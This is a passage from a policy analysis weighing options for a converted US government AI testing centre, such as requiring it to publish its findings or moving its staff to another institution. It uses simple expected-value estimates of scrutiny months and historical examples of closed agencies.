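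But governments often replace bodies without improving them. James and colleagues found that the replacements for closed British executive agencies performed no better than the originals, and that missing official targets did not make an agency more likely to close. The ministers who closed these agencies mostly wanted to make their mark, so their record may be a poor guide to what a careful legislator could achieve.

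### Keeping the body under a duty to publish

Congress could keep the centre and require it to publish what it finds, which the House committee's bill leaves optional.

In the model, a duty to publish adds some scrutiny before the willing government takes office. Suppose there is a 25% chance that Congress enacts the duty and the administration obeys it. Suppose also that a month of required publication is worth half a month of full scrutiny, because officials can still ignore the findings. Over 24 months, the duty yields 0.25 × 0.5 × 24 = 3 expected months of full scrutiny, which raises the total for keeping the body from 22 to 25. Publication would also reduce false assurance, since readers could see how much testing had taken place. If the attempt failed, campaigners would still have the body they started with, but they would have used effort that could have gone elsewhere.

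The duty would have to cover more than finished reports. An administration that had to publish every assessment could order fewer of them, much as the consumer bureau's leaders cut inspections that the law required only in general terms. A better rule would apply to every major new model from a company that has an agreement with the centre. The centre would have to publish either its findings or a statement that it did not test the model, with the reason, within, say, 90 days of the model's release. This rule would be harder to evade, and a statement that no test was done would still be informative.

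Companies might respond to publication by withdrawing from voluntary testing, which would leave the centre with nothing to publish and could also slow any revival. The British experience is fairly encouraging, because the institute publishes regularly and does not seem to have lost access. American companies might worry more about findings from their own government, which can restrict their sales. Giving them a few weeks to fix a flaw before publication would remove the most reasonable objection.

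### Moving the staff elsewhere

The other intermediate option is to close the converted body but move its team, the hardest part to rebuild, together to another public institution. This would also remove a name that people might wrongly trust. The National Biological Service is an example of such a move, and the Bureau of Mines shows the result of closing a body without moving its team together.

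Suppose a team that has moved could resume public scrutiny in seven months, since it would need a new mandate and new agreements with companies but few new people. Moving then yields 0.5 × (48 − 7) = 20.5 months of scrutiny, which is 2.75 more than closing the body and dispersing its staff, and 1.5 less than keeping it. If the team goes on testing in its new home, its work during the wait is worth as much as if it had stayed. Moving is then better than keeping if the monthly harm from false assurance alone outweighs the value of 1.5 ÷ 24, or about 0.06, of a month's scrutiny. So if false assurance is a serious problem, moving the staff is better than either keeping the body or closing it and dispersing them, provided the move works.

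Moving the US centre's team to a new host may well not work. The Commerce secretary could move it into one of NIST's laboratories without new legislation, but he serves the administration that converted the centre, and he could choose a host that wanted the extra posts but not the testing. Congress could name the host in law, but the president could veto the bill. The companies' memoranda name the centre, so the companies would have to agree to deal with the new host. People might also come to trust the new host's name just as they had trusted the centre's.

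Lewis describes how Ezra Taft Benson, Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics after Eisenhower took office and divided its functions between two other agencies. The bureau had annoyed members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices and angered Southern conservatives with a survey of a Mississippi community. Its work formally continued, but if a commerce secretary divided the AI centre's team in the same way, a later government would have to reassemble it, and the seven months in this calculation could easily become twelve.
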